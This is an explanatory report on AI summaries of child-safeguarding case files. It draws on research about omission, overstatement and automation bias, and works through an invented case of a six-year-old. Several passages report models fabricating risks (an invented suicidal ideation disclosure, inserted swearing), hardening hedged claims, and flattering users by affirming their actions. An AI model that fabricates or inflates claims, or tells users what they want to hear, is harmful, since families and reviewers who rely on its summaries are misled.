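A reader needs both entries to see the connection. On its own, the bruise would look like a minor injury from months ago, and the silence would look like shyness. If a tool had a 70% chance of keeping each entry, and the chances were independent, it would keep both only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

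People also tend to raise safeguarding concerns indirectly. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, has studied a related problem in medicine, where patients' needs for housing, food and money often go unrecorded. He told TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data* that such needs are often "said quietly, said indirectly, said in a second language", or not put into words at all. A child may raise a safeguarding concern just as indirectly, by saying she doesn't like Tuesdays, the day her mother works late.

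For *Do nurses document all discussions of patient problems and nursing interventions* (2022), Song, Zolnoori and colleagues, including Topaz, recorded home nursing visits in 2021 and compared what people said with the patients' records. According to TechTarget, 50.5% of the problems and 20.8% of the nursing actions discussed were missing from the records. Topaz and colleagues explain that some of the problems fell outside the clinicians' job, and others did not seem serious enough to write down.

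The nurses wrote those records themselves, so the figures measure human omission. Topaz worries that an AI scribe will make its own selection from the same conversation, with less understanding of the context. He also sees a possible benefit, since a tool might keep a passing comment about food or housing that a rushed clinician would never have typed, though this depends on the model identifying the comment as important.

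*Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* compared the social needs that software found in medical notes with patients' own survey answers. The software missed many of the needs that patients reported, and the gaps were largest for subjects such as drug use, which notes often describe indirectly or leave out. The study could not separate needs the software overlooked from those clinicians had never written down. The system extracted information and did not write summaries, but a summary tool may miss needs in the same way because it also has to recognise indirect descriptions in order to keep them.

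### How to measure omission

An omission rate expresses the loss as a fraction:

**omission rate = important source facts missing from the summary ÷ important source facts in the source record**

The result depends heavily on what counts as important. The 40-word summary of Ellie's file can score anything from 0% to 100%:

| Facts that count as important | Missing from the summary | Omission rate |
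|---|---|---|
| Ellie's daily care: (d), (e) | None | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| All six lettered facts | (a), (f) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Possible reasons to start enquiries: (a), (c), (f) | (a), (f) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Unexplained signs in the child: (a), (f) | (a), (f) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

A researcher could also divide the number of missing important facts by the total number of entries in the file, important or not. If Ellie's file had 200 entries, the rate would be 1%. The rate also depends on what counts as one fact. The bruise and its two explanations could count as one fact or three, so a summary that mentioned the bruise but not the conflicting explanations could have either no omissions or two.

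Published definitions of omission differ in the same way. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts only missing information that was necessary for safe and effective care. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians whether the note left out anything they would have included.

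### Rates from medical studies

Asgari and colleagues provide the most detailed count. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Across all 18 experiments, one of which used notes that clinicians had written, the totals were:

| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1,712 | 191 |
| Sentences checked | 49,590 in transcripts | 12,999 in notes |
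| Rate | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Major errors | 286 (17% of omissions) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 64 | 19 |

The 3.45% omission rate looks low partly because the denominator includes every sentence in the transcripts, even greetings and small talk. If only a quarter of the sentences had been clinically relevant, the same omissions would give a rate of about 14%. The notes averaged nearly four omissions each, with about two major omissions for every three notes.

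Asgari and colleagues use "hallucination" for any statement the transcript does not support. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, about 0.6% of all sentences in the notes. Another 56 denied something relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 guessed at the cause of a condition. Doctors rated a larger share of hallucinations than omissions as major, so the researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

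Everyone who wrote the study worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline instructions came from the company's product. The GPT-4 version they tested is now well out of date. An actor in a mock consultation has no reason to hide anything, unlike a parent who fears losing a child.

Taylor and colleagues measured omissions per note rather than per sentence. At UC Davis Health, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes it produced. They found omissions in 64 of these (18%) and rated the omissions in seven notes (2%) 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity, which meant a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected them. The physicians checked the notes from memory, usually within hours of the visit, so they could not count omitted details that they had also forgotten.

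One summary omitted a discussion of safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living. A physician rated the omission 3, so it is not among the seven serious cases, but an adult social worker might well consider the missing information the most important part of the note.

The 18% and the 3.45% are not directly comparable, because a note with five omissions counts once in Taylor's figure and up to five times in Asgari's. The audio-only result from Menz and colleagues, 358 of 2,160 details (17%), uses a third denominator, a fixed list of items the researchers knew in advance to be relevant.

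*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries that two older OpenAI models wrote of 100 emergency visits, and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. That average is less reassuring in safeguarding, where losing one entry could do more harm than many trivial errors.

### Whether people omit less

An AI omission matters less if the worker would have left out the same fact. Medical comparisons of AI and human notes are mixed. Asgari and colleagues assessed clinicians' notes in only one experiment, and found fewer omissions than in the model's notes but slightly more hallucinations. HealthDay reports that 11 AI scribes tested for the US veterans' health service did worse than people across five simulated scenarios, and that the researchers were particularly concerned about missing information.

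Other studies favour the tools. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes and gave the AI versions 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians' own. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports a study of 20,302 annual check-ups, 5,076 of them with AI-written notes. On average, the AI notes recorded more psychiatric and neurological symptoms than the human-written ones.

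These results probably differ partly because the human notes used for comparison varied in detail. A tool that looks thorough beside a doctor's three typed lines will look incomplete beside the notes of a doctor who has time to write everything down. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that the safety of these tools remains an open question until researchers compare patients' outcomes under them with outcomes under other ways of taking notes.

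All of these rates come from medicine, and councils should be wary of applying them to their own files. A patient at an appointment usually wants the doctor to know what is wrong, and the doctor has a fairly settled list of things to record. Ellie's file covers many months and has several authors, and some of the people in it may not want anyone to connect the entries.

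## How a summary overstates a risk

A summary can keep every important entry and still mislead, because a small change in wording can make an entry sound much worse. The table shows five ways this happens. The second and third examples come from Ellie's file, and the last is the remark fabricated in the first summary of that file. The other two start from entries invented for the table.

| What changes | Source record | AI case summary |
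|---|---|---|
| An allegation becomes a fact | Ellie's grandmother told the school that the stepfather drinks every night. | The stepfather drinks every night. |
| A past problem becomes a current one | Her mother had treatment for depression five years ago and recovered. | Her mother suffers from depression. |
| One event becomes a pattern | Police once attended an argument at the home and found no offence. | There is a history of domestic abuse in the household. |
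| A cautious phrase loses its qualifier | The health visitor thought the mother might be struggling to cope. | The health visitor found that the mother was struggling to cope. |
| A risk is invented | (Nothing in the file) | Ellie says that her mother is often in bed when she gets home. |

Some overstated risks are invented, such as the false report of suicidal ideation that one social worker caught. The rest start from something real, so a reviewer who searches the file for "depression" will find it and may not read on to the date.

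Checking for each change separately helps, because a sentence can pass one check and fail another. The evaluation checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has separate questions about dropped hedges (words such as "may" that weaken a claim), who made the claim, and guesses that have turned into facts. For example, "The grandmother reported that the stepfather is an alcoholic" still names its source, but the grandmother never said that.

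### Why the wording gets firmer

Length limits partly explain why a summary overstates a risk. The grandmother's allegation takes eleven words with its source and five without. A sentence also stays grammatical without "five years ago" or "found no offence", so a model can drop either phrase to save space and leave no visible gap. The summary then omits who made the claim, the date, or what someone looked for and did not find.

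Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa measured similar losses in summaries of speech in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), using a small language model to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Words about time fell from about 3.6% of the text to 3.3%, and conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" became much rarer. Institutional and technical terms became more prominent. Words expressing certainty also became less common, so the summaries did not simply sound more certain than the speakers.

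A second model then judged whether each video was medically sound. Only 10 of the 74 were, but the model accepted 40 as sound when it had the summaries, compared with 5 when it had the full transcripts. The researchers suggest that summarising made misleading videos look more coherent and authoritative. However, the experiment cannot show which change in wording caused the errors, and it did not test human readers.

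A summary could also overstate a risk by replacing informal words with professional terms. If a neighbour says that a couple "have a shout now and then", a summary might call this "verbal conflict" or "domestic abuse". A reviewer could take either term to mean that a professional has assessed the relationship, when the only evidence is what the neighbour overheard.

Models also make claims firmer when the task doesn't require shortening the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for a different audience. Another model compared the certainty of the two versions, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of 129 people. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences changed in certainty, and four of the five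 models raised it more often than they lowered it. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

The way developers train models may contribute to overstatement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty. In another study it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user's wording was anxious. Severe situations and anxious wording are both common in safeguarding records.

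Templates can add to the problem. Suppose a council's form has a heading for domestic abuse. The police visit is the only entry in Ellie's file that seems related to it, so the model puts it there. The sentence may be accurate and include the fact that police found no offence, but placing it under that heading labels the argument as abuse. System C, a supplier of social-care software, sells an AI transcription tool that helps to fill in forms. The company's examples of possible errors include a summary that records a particular risk to someone when nobody discussed it. The company says it designed the tool to avoid this and tested it thoroughly, but it gives no error rates.

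The question a worker asks can have a similar effect. If the worker asks "What are the risks to Ellie?", a model will probably include the bruise, but it may add the depression and the police visit to make the list of risks fuller, and it has no reason to mention the mother's recovery. Asking "What does the file contain about the mother's health?" would be more likely to return both the depression and the recovery. These explanations about templates and questions are inferred from how the tools work. A council could test them by running the same files with and without the risk headings, and with both kinds of question.

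### How copies come to look like confirmation

Suppose the sentence about a history of domestic abuse goes into Ellie's assessment. The social worker shares the assessment with Ellie's school, the school repeats the claim in its report to a child protection conference, and the conference minutes include it again. The next worker finds the claim in three documents by different authors, so it looks well supported, even though all three are based on one police visit.

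A reader who mistakes copies for separate reports can become far too confident. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10% chance of abuse in the home, and that a report of abuse is three times as likely where abuse is happening as where it is not. One report raises the probability to 25%, and three independent reports would raise it to 75%. If two of the three are copies, they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 25%.

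Each rewrite can also make the claim sound more certain. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase radiology sentences five times, each time from the previous version. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat, so the errors did not cancel out. A worker who pastes a sentence unchanged avoids this problem but still creates another copy of it.

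A tool that summarises the whole file may then treat the copies as agreement between agencies. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested how well AI research tools combine many documents. The seven systems included two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research. For each conclusion in a report, one automated agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model then scored how well the conclusion fitted all that evidence.

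In every combination of system and question set, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence warranted. For Gemini Deep Research, it was 85% to 93%. These systems were writing research reports from documents that often openly disagreed. The three documents about Ellie would all agree, so there would be even less to prompt a model to hedge.

### The experiment on scientific papers

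*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested 4,900 summaries from ten models for this kind of error. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers called a conclusion broad if it described a whole category of people without saying how many, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. One of the summarised papers had found that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

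Summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves, but the models varied greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. These are the corresponding numbers for summaries of the same abstracts:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
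| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Across the experiment, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it.

Experts had already summarised the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would, which is slightly more than twice as many rather than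 nearly five times as many. The experts were a demanding comparison, because other human summarisers, such as university press offices, have more incentive to exaggerate.

Belem and colleagues later had five newer models summarise 500 academic abstracts. The models raised the certainty of claims 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which also tested newer models, found that they rated scientific conclusions, including unquantified generalisations, more highly than either laypeople or experts did. That may help explain why models use such generalisations so freely.

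Newer results also undermine Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation of Claude, which they made because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21% of the claims it summarised from abstracts, the second-highest share of the five models. Singha Roy and colleagues found more overstated conclusions from Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 than from the GPT-5.6 models. The three studies measured different things, but a 2025 result is not enough reason for a council to assume that one developer's models are safer.

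### Whether the result applies to case notes

Some of these errors have close equivalents in social care. The change from past to present tense turns the mother's old depression into a current illness. Describing one police visit as "a history" is much like reporting a finding about particular patients over 26 weeks without those limits.

There is also reason to expect fewer errors when a model summarises case notes. Its training data probably included many general statements about diabetes drugs, and it may slip into their familiar wording, but the data included nothing about Ellie's mother. Belem and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why their models distorted radiology reports, which describe a particular patient, less than scientific findings. When the models rewrote the full findings of a report, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty.

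Even a low rate of overstatement could matter in a long document. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 2.8% of the sentences, and at that rate a 40-sentence assessment would have about one sentence firmer than its source. The models in this test were told to paraphrase or simplify the reports, not condense them, so a summary might lose more. Radiologists also have established conventions for expressing doubt, whereas a case file mixes police reports, teachers' emails and remarks from relatives.

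A summary that sounds more certain than its source can also understate a risk. For example, "The worker saw no obvious signs of neglect" could become "There is no neglect", which overstates how safe the child is. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true, and neither they nor Belem and colleagues measured whether models exaggerate danger more than reassurance. Their findings give reason to expect that case summaries will sometimes be too definite, but a council cannot use them to determine whether its summaries will make families look more dangerous overall.

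### What a false alarm costs

If a manager believes there is a history of domestic abuse, a social worker may interview Ellie alone, contact her doctor and question her mother about the relationship. These steps are reasonable when the evidence supports them, but otherwise they intrude on a family that has done nothing to prompt them, and Ellie, who is six, may come away thinking that her mother is in trouble.

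Suspicion can also continue after an enquiry that finds nothing, because the enquiry leaves an entry in the file and a later summary may treat "previous domestic abuse enquiry" as further history of abuse. Smaller errors can damage a reputation too. According to CARE, some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that their tools had inserted foul language. If a parent is wrongly recorded as swearing at a social worker, the next worker may expect hostility before the first visit.

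Families who find a false claim in their records may become less willing to talk. A mother who sees her past depression recorded as a current risk has a reason not to tell anyone if she becomes ill again. Public acceptance of the tools already depends on someone catching such errors. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School found that people were fairly content with a digital note-taker as long as a human checked the output, but strongly disliked having no human involved, particularly in social care.

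### Whether over-warning is the safer error

Many people would accept these costs. An unnecessary enquiry is unpleasant, but a missed case of abuse can end in a child's death. If a miss does *M* units of harm and an unnecessary enquiry does *F*, then an enquiry is worthwhile whenever the probability of abuse is above:

**F ÷ (F + M)**

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary enquiry, the threshold for an enquiry is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, so a council should accept dozens of false alarms to find one abused child. Over-warning also puts the false claim in the summary, where a reviewer can check it against the source record, provided they do not simply accept it. An enquiry into the wrong problem may even uncover a real one, for example when a worker who visits about domestic abuse notices a bruise.

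The seriousness of missing a case justifies acting on weak evidence, but it does not justify describing that evidence as strong. The legal threshold for an enquiry, reasonable cause to suspect, already takes the danger of a miss into account. A manager can start an enquiry over one unexplained bruise even when the summary describes it exactly as the school did. If the summary exaggerates, the manager unknowingly applies a cautious threshold to evidence that the tool has already inflated, so the same danger is counted twice.

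The argument also depends on a team having time to follow up every alarm. Suppose that 10 children in a team's caseload are being abused and the team has time for 20 enquiries this month. With accurate summaries, the team flags 9 of the 10 children and 11 families where nothing is wrong, and it can look into all 20 cases. With summaries that overstate risk, it flags all 10 children but also 50 other families. All 60 cases look equally serious, because the summaries have lost the dates and qualifiers that would have helped the manager rank them. If the manager in effect picks 20 at random, the team will reach three or four of the abused children on average. With time for all 60 enquiries, the team would reach all 10 children, but 39 more families would go through an unnecessary enquiry than with accurate summaries.

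## How a summary steers a reviewer's attention

A busy manager with a long file will open only a few documents before deciding what to do, and a summary can determine which ones.

### From the first line to the decision

A summary can act on a reviewer in four steps. It gives the reviewer a first hypothesis about the family. That hypothesis prompts some questions and not others, and the questions lead to particular documents in the file. The reviewer then has to write down a decision, and the summary offers ready-made wording for it. Here is how two managers might go through these steps with the two invented summaries of Ellie's file:

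| Step | 40-word summary, without the bruise and the silence | Summary with "a history of domestic abuse" |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | A settled family whose problems are in the past | Violence between the adults |
| Questions | Does the mother still need any support? | Does the mother feel safe at home? |
| Documents opened | The latest visit note | The police notification |
| Words of the decision | "No current concerns" | "Domestic abuse in the household" |

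Each manager asks a sensible question about the family as the summary describes it. But the mother's support needs give them no reason to open a school entry from month 4. If Ellie's file had 200 entries and the first manager opened five at random, she would have about a 5% chance of finding the bruise or the silence, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding both.

The second manager has a better chance of finding the error because the phrase "domestic abuse" leads her to the police notification, but she still has to read as far as the outcome.

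### Missed problems and followed false cues

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to look less for other evidence. It can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to accept a wrong output. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call these "omission errors" and "commission errors" respectively. An omission error is made by the reviewer, so it is different from an omission in a summary, which is information the text wrongly leaves out.

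An omission in a summary tends to make a reviewer miss a problem, and an overstatement tends to make them follow a false cue, but either error can have either effect. A manager who spends her visit asking about domestic abuse that the summary overstated may never get to the bruise. Another may follow a false cue and arrange a mental health assessment because the summary left out the mother's recovery. A false reassurance can cause both mistakes at once, as it would have for anyone who accepted the doll in the Victorian court report as evidence of good parenting.

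In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants carried out a simulated flight task that included monitoring instruments. Some had a computer that also watched the instruments and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and accurate instruments.

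These participants had the correct information in front of them the whole time. A manager reading a summary has to make the extra effort of opening another document to find it, so she might miss more. On the other hand, people in a flight simulator have little reason to question the computer's motives or sources, while social workers learn to treat every account of a family as partial. The experiment shows that people make both mistakes when they have an imperfect aid, but not how often a safeguarding team would make them.

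### First impressions before AI

Reviewers held on to wrong first impressions before AI-generated summaries existed. In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (1999), Eileen Munro analysed the reports of British public inquiries into child abuse cases and found that professionals often based their assessments on a narrow range of evidence. They favoured information that was vivid, easily available, or the first or last to arrive, and overlooked important facts that other professionals knew. They were also slow to revise their view of a family despite mounting contrary evidence, and were more critical of new information that conflicted with that view than of information that supported it.

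The errors in Munro's sample were not random. They resemble anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay too close to a first impression or figure. Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so we can't use the sample to estimate how common these errors are in ordinary casework.

A manager whose team's summaries are usually right has good reason to start from them, but she goes wrong if she then revises her view too little. As a rough illustration, suppose the 40-word summary leads her to put the chance that someone is harming Ellie at 5%, and she then happens to find both missing entries. Suppose also that a bruise with conflicting explanations is four times as likely if someone is harming Ellie as if nobody is, and the silence three times as likely. If the two signs are independent, the chance should rise to about 39%. But a manager who already thinks of this as a settled family may put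 the bruise down to rough play and the silence to shyness. If she treats each sign as only one and a half times as likely under harm, she will reach only about 11% from the same entries.

The order of the case file could also affect a reviewer's first impression. Case files usually run from old to new, so a model that gives more weight to the start of its source would emphasise old events, such as the mother's treatment for depression. A reviewer who gives most weight to the summary's opening sentence would then repeat the model's bias towards what comes first.

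AI may help with this problem. A worker who has known a family for years may already be anchored to her own view of them, and a summary might make her reconsider it. A justice social worker in the workshops run for Iriss described the problem as "knowing too much about a case", because "you can become too narrow in your view". Participants valued ChatGPT as a "critical friend" that challenged their assumptions and offered other perspectives.

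How critical such a friend is depends on the model and the worker's prompt. Iriss itself cites research in which language models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described manipulation or deception. That research concerned personal advice, not case files, but a worker who asks a model to confirm that Ellie's family is settled may well get a fluent confirmation.

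A shared summary also shapes every reviewer's first impression. When a manager, a conference chair and a new worker each read the notes for themselves, they may start from different hypotheses, and one may notice what the others missed. They are more likely to miss the same thing if they all start from the same summary.

### Experiments on readers of AI summaries

In a 1981 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that describing the same options differently can change which one people choose, an effect called framing. More recently, researchers have asked whether a language model's rewording has such an effect.

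Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) ran a two-stage study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. In the first stage, several models summarised news interviews and Amazon reviews of electronic goods. Another model labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed. Averaged across the models, this happened in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in content to the beginning of its source than to the middle.

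The second stage measured the effect on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The university and the paper's abstract both describe this as a 32% increase, but it is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%.

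That is a large effect, but the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme framing changes, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. These changes are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that across four models, reversals between negative and positive made up 1.6% to 4.0% of the review summaries and less than 1% of the interview summaries. Most of the other changes were to or from neutral, and nobody measured how those affected readers.

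The comparison also leaves the cause uncertain. A summary is shorter and tidier than a review, which might make a product more appealing even when the summary is accurate. A third group that read accurate summaries would have separated this effect from the effect of inaccuracy.

Peer reviewers raised doubts about the labels too. One reviewer of the submission by Alessa and colleagues objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the method forces each into a single category. In an example from the earlier version, a customer called a tablet fun, fast and attractive, but complained about its storage, speakers and battery and decided to return it. The labelling model rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. Yet a shopper might consider the summary fair, because it mentioned that the customer liked the apps and customisation as well as the decision to return the tablet.

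The interview results are closer to social care, because interviews are conversations and often cover troubling subjects. The four models in the earlier version turned a neutral source negative in 7.3% to 8.6% of interview summaries, and a negative source neutral in 8.9% to 13.1%. If summaries of home visits had similar shifts, some families would look worse than they should, and a slightly larger number of worrying conversations would look calmer than they were. The researchers later added two newer models at the request of the paper's reviewers. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed the framing of 45.9% of interviews and Google's Gemma 3 27B changed 41.9%, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four. All six models are small or old by current standards.

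Alessa told UC San Diego that the effect could be "much more extreme" in a high-stakes setting. It could also be smaller, because a manager deciding about a child has a file to consult and a professional duty to look beyond the summary, whereas someone buying a headlamp has little reason to do so.

An experiment with more at stake suggests that people's trust in an AI summary varies with the stage of the decision. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a randomised trial on a car-sales website in Asia, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. For nine months from November 2024, the site showed shoppers either no review summary or one with one of two kinds of framing and one of three kinds of source label. According to a discussant's slides published by the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, the main finding was that telling shoppers AI had written the summary increased their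 engagement early on but made them less likely to buy.

If reviewers behave at all like these shoppers, they may become cautious too late. A manager might refuse on principle to use an AI summary as grounds for closing a case, but still use it to choose which documents to open first. By the time she doubts the summary, she may have read only the entries that agree with it.

### How social workers used AI output

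In two studies, researchers watched social workers use a language model on cases, but neither study measured the quality of the workers' decisions. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with two social service agencies in a Southeast Asian country. After design workshops with 27 practitioners, they built a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could turn rough notes into formal reports, assess a client's risks or strengths, and suggest a plan. In May 2024, another 24 practitioners tried it on anonymised notes from their own recent cases and talked the researchers through what they were doing.

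Their comments match several of the steps in the table above. One worker said reading a generated assessment made her think of things "that I should probably look into" and might otherwise have overlooked. Another said she thought more about the case because of how the tool sorted the client's problems into categories. Newer workers said it gave them a direction or somewhere to start. Three participants said they could copy and paste the wording of the reports, though one of them would first correct mistakes, such as a misinterpreted nickname.

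Most of these comments are favourable, and the praise may be deserved. Workers in the earlier workshops had said that piecing together many pages of notes sometimes made them miss warning signs that are visible only in the information as a whole. A good summary could put Ellie's bruise and her silence next to each other for the first time. But the tool could also prompt a worker to look into the wrong thing, and the study did not check which prompts were sound. Several workshop participants worried that inexperienced staff would not recognise a poor suggestion and would adopt it.

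The justice social workers in the Iriss study expressed the same concern, and one expected a newer worker to use the tool as "a bit more of a crutch". The 16 participants assessed one fictional case without ChatGPT and then explored another with it. The output contained no planted errors, so the workshops could not test whether participants would catch them. Iriss concluded that there is limited evidence of people overriding or resisting AI, and suggested that some workers may feel they lack the authority or time to challenge it.

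None of the experiments or workshops described here gave social workers summaries with known errors and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who had the full file. The claim that an omission in a case summary leads a manager to miss a safeguarding concern therefore combines findings that models leave things out, that people with an automated aid overlook what it doesn't flag, and that child protection workers stick to early impressions. The claim that an overstatement leads to an unnecessary enquiry rests on evidence from simulated flights and shopping. Both inferences are reasonable but indirect, and they give no basis for estimating how many decisions would change.

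A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give experienced managers the same fictional file with an accurate summary, one that omits the bruise, one that exaggerates the police visit, or no summary. They would record which documents each manager opened, in what order, and what the manager decided. The record of opened documents would matter as much as the decision, because with it researchers could distinguish a manager who never saw the bruise from one who saw it and thought it harmless.

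### Why call screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores

The best evidence from real child protection decisions is more encouraging, though it concerns a risk score rather than a summary. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, meaning send it for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. When the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, it labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to screen it in.

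Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some facts about families. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. The fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including a period before the tool existed.

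| Group of cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score would be "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score would be "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
| Workers saw a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Workers saw a "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |
| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Workers saw a score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | Around 30% |

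The first two rows suggest that the tool changed what workers did, but the last two show that workers did not follow it blindly. Among calls with similar displayed scores, workers investigated those with understated risk about twice as often as the others. Even when the predicted risk of a child entering care was more than 12 points too low, they were about as likely to investigate a case that should have been labelled "mandatory" as one that was.

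These comparisons assume the recalculated score is correct, which it may not be. The investigation results give that assumption some independent support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

The screeners avoided many missed problems but were less good at resisting false cues such as inflated scores. They investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labelled "mandatory", only nine percentage points below the rate for all cases with that label. This may be partly because dismissing a labelled case required a supervisor's approval. Many of the mislabelled cases probably also carried a fairly high risk, so investigating them was not necessarily wrong. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that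 screeners corrected for overestimates.

That asymmetry may not hold elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland where people had made the errors in the recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high. Which errors people resist may depend on the outcome they already favour.

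The Allegheny workers had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation, which a reviewer can lose when working from a summary. They heard the allegation from the caller and could look up the family's records in the county's data system. The fault affected the score but not those records, so a worker could see a history of earlier referrals that the tool had counted as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived, so they had practice in reading the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after a tool's introduction would do as well.

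A worker can't learn from a score of 14 whether a child has a bruise, so they still have to find out about the family. A case summary reads like an account of the family, so it can seem sufficient even when it omits the bruise. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a version of the tool that would also have displayed the facts behind each score. They thought workers might have spotted the fault sooner, but might equally have trusted the distilled version and stopped examining the original data, which would have made missed problems more likely.

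The type of task may also matter. The paper distinguishes automation bias from algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have mostly found aversion where a tool predicts the future, such as a student's grades or a defendant's behaviour, and automation bias where it reports on the present, such as a fault in an aircraft. A risk score is a forecast, and experienced workers may feel entitled to disagree with it. A summary is supposed to report what the file contains, so it belongs with the tools that people tend to over-trust. A worker who has caught her tool inventing a disclosure might still become averse to it and ignore its accurate warnings.

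The study is retrospective, so it cannot establish which of these conditions produced the result. It also excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate, including allegations of bodily injury and sexual abuse, because workers had no choice about those. Its results therefore come from less clear-cut calls, where a reviewer's judgement matters most but the allegations are less grave.

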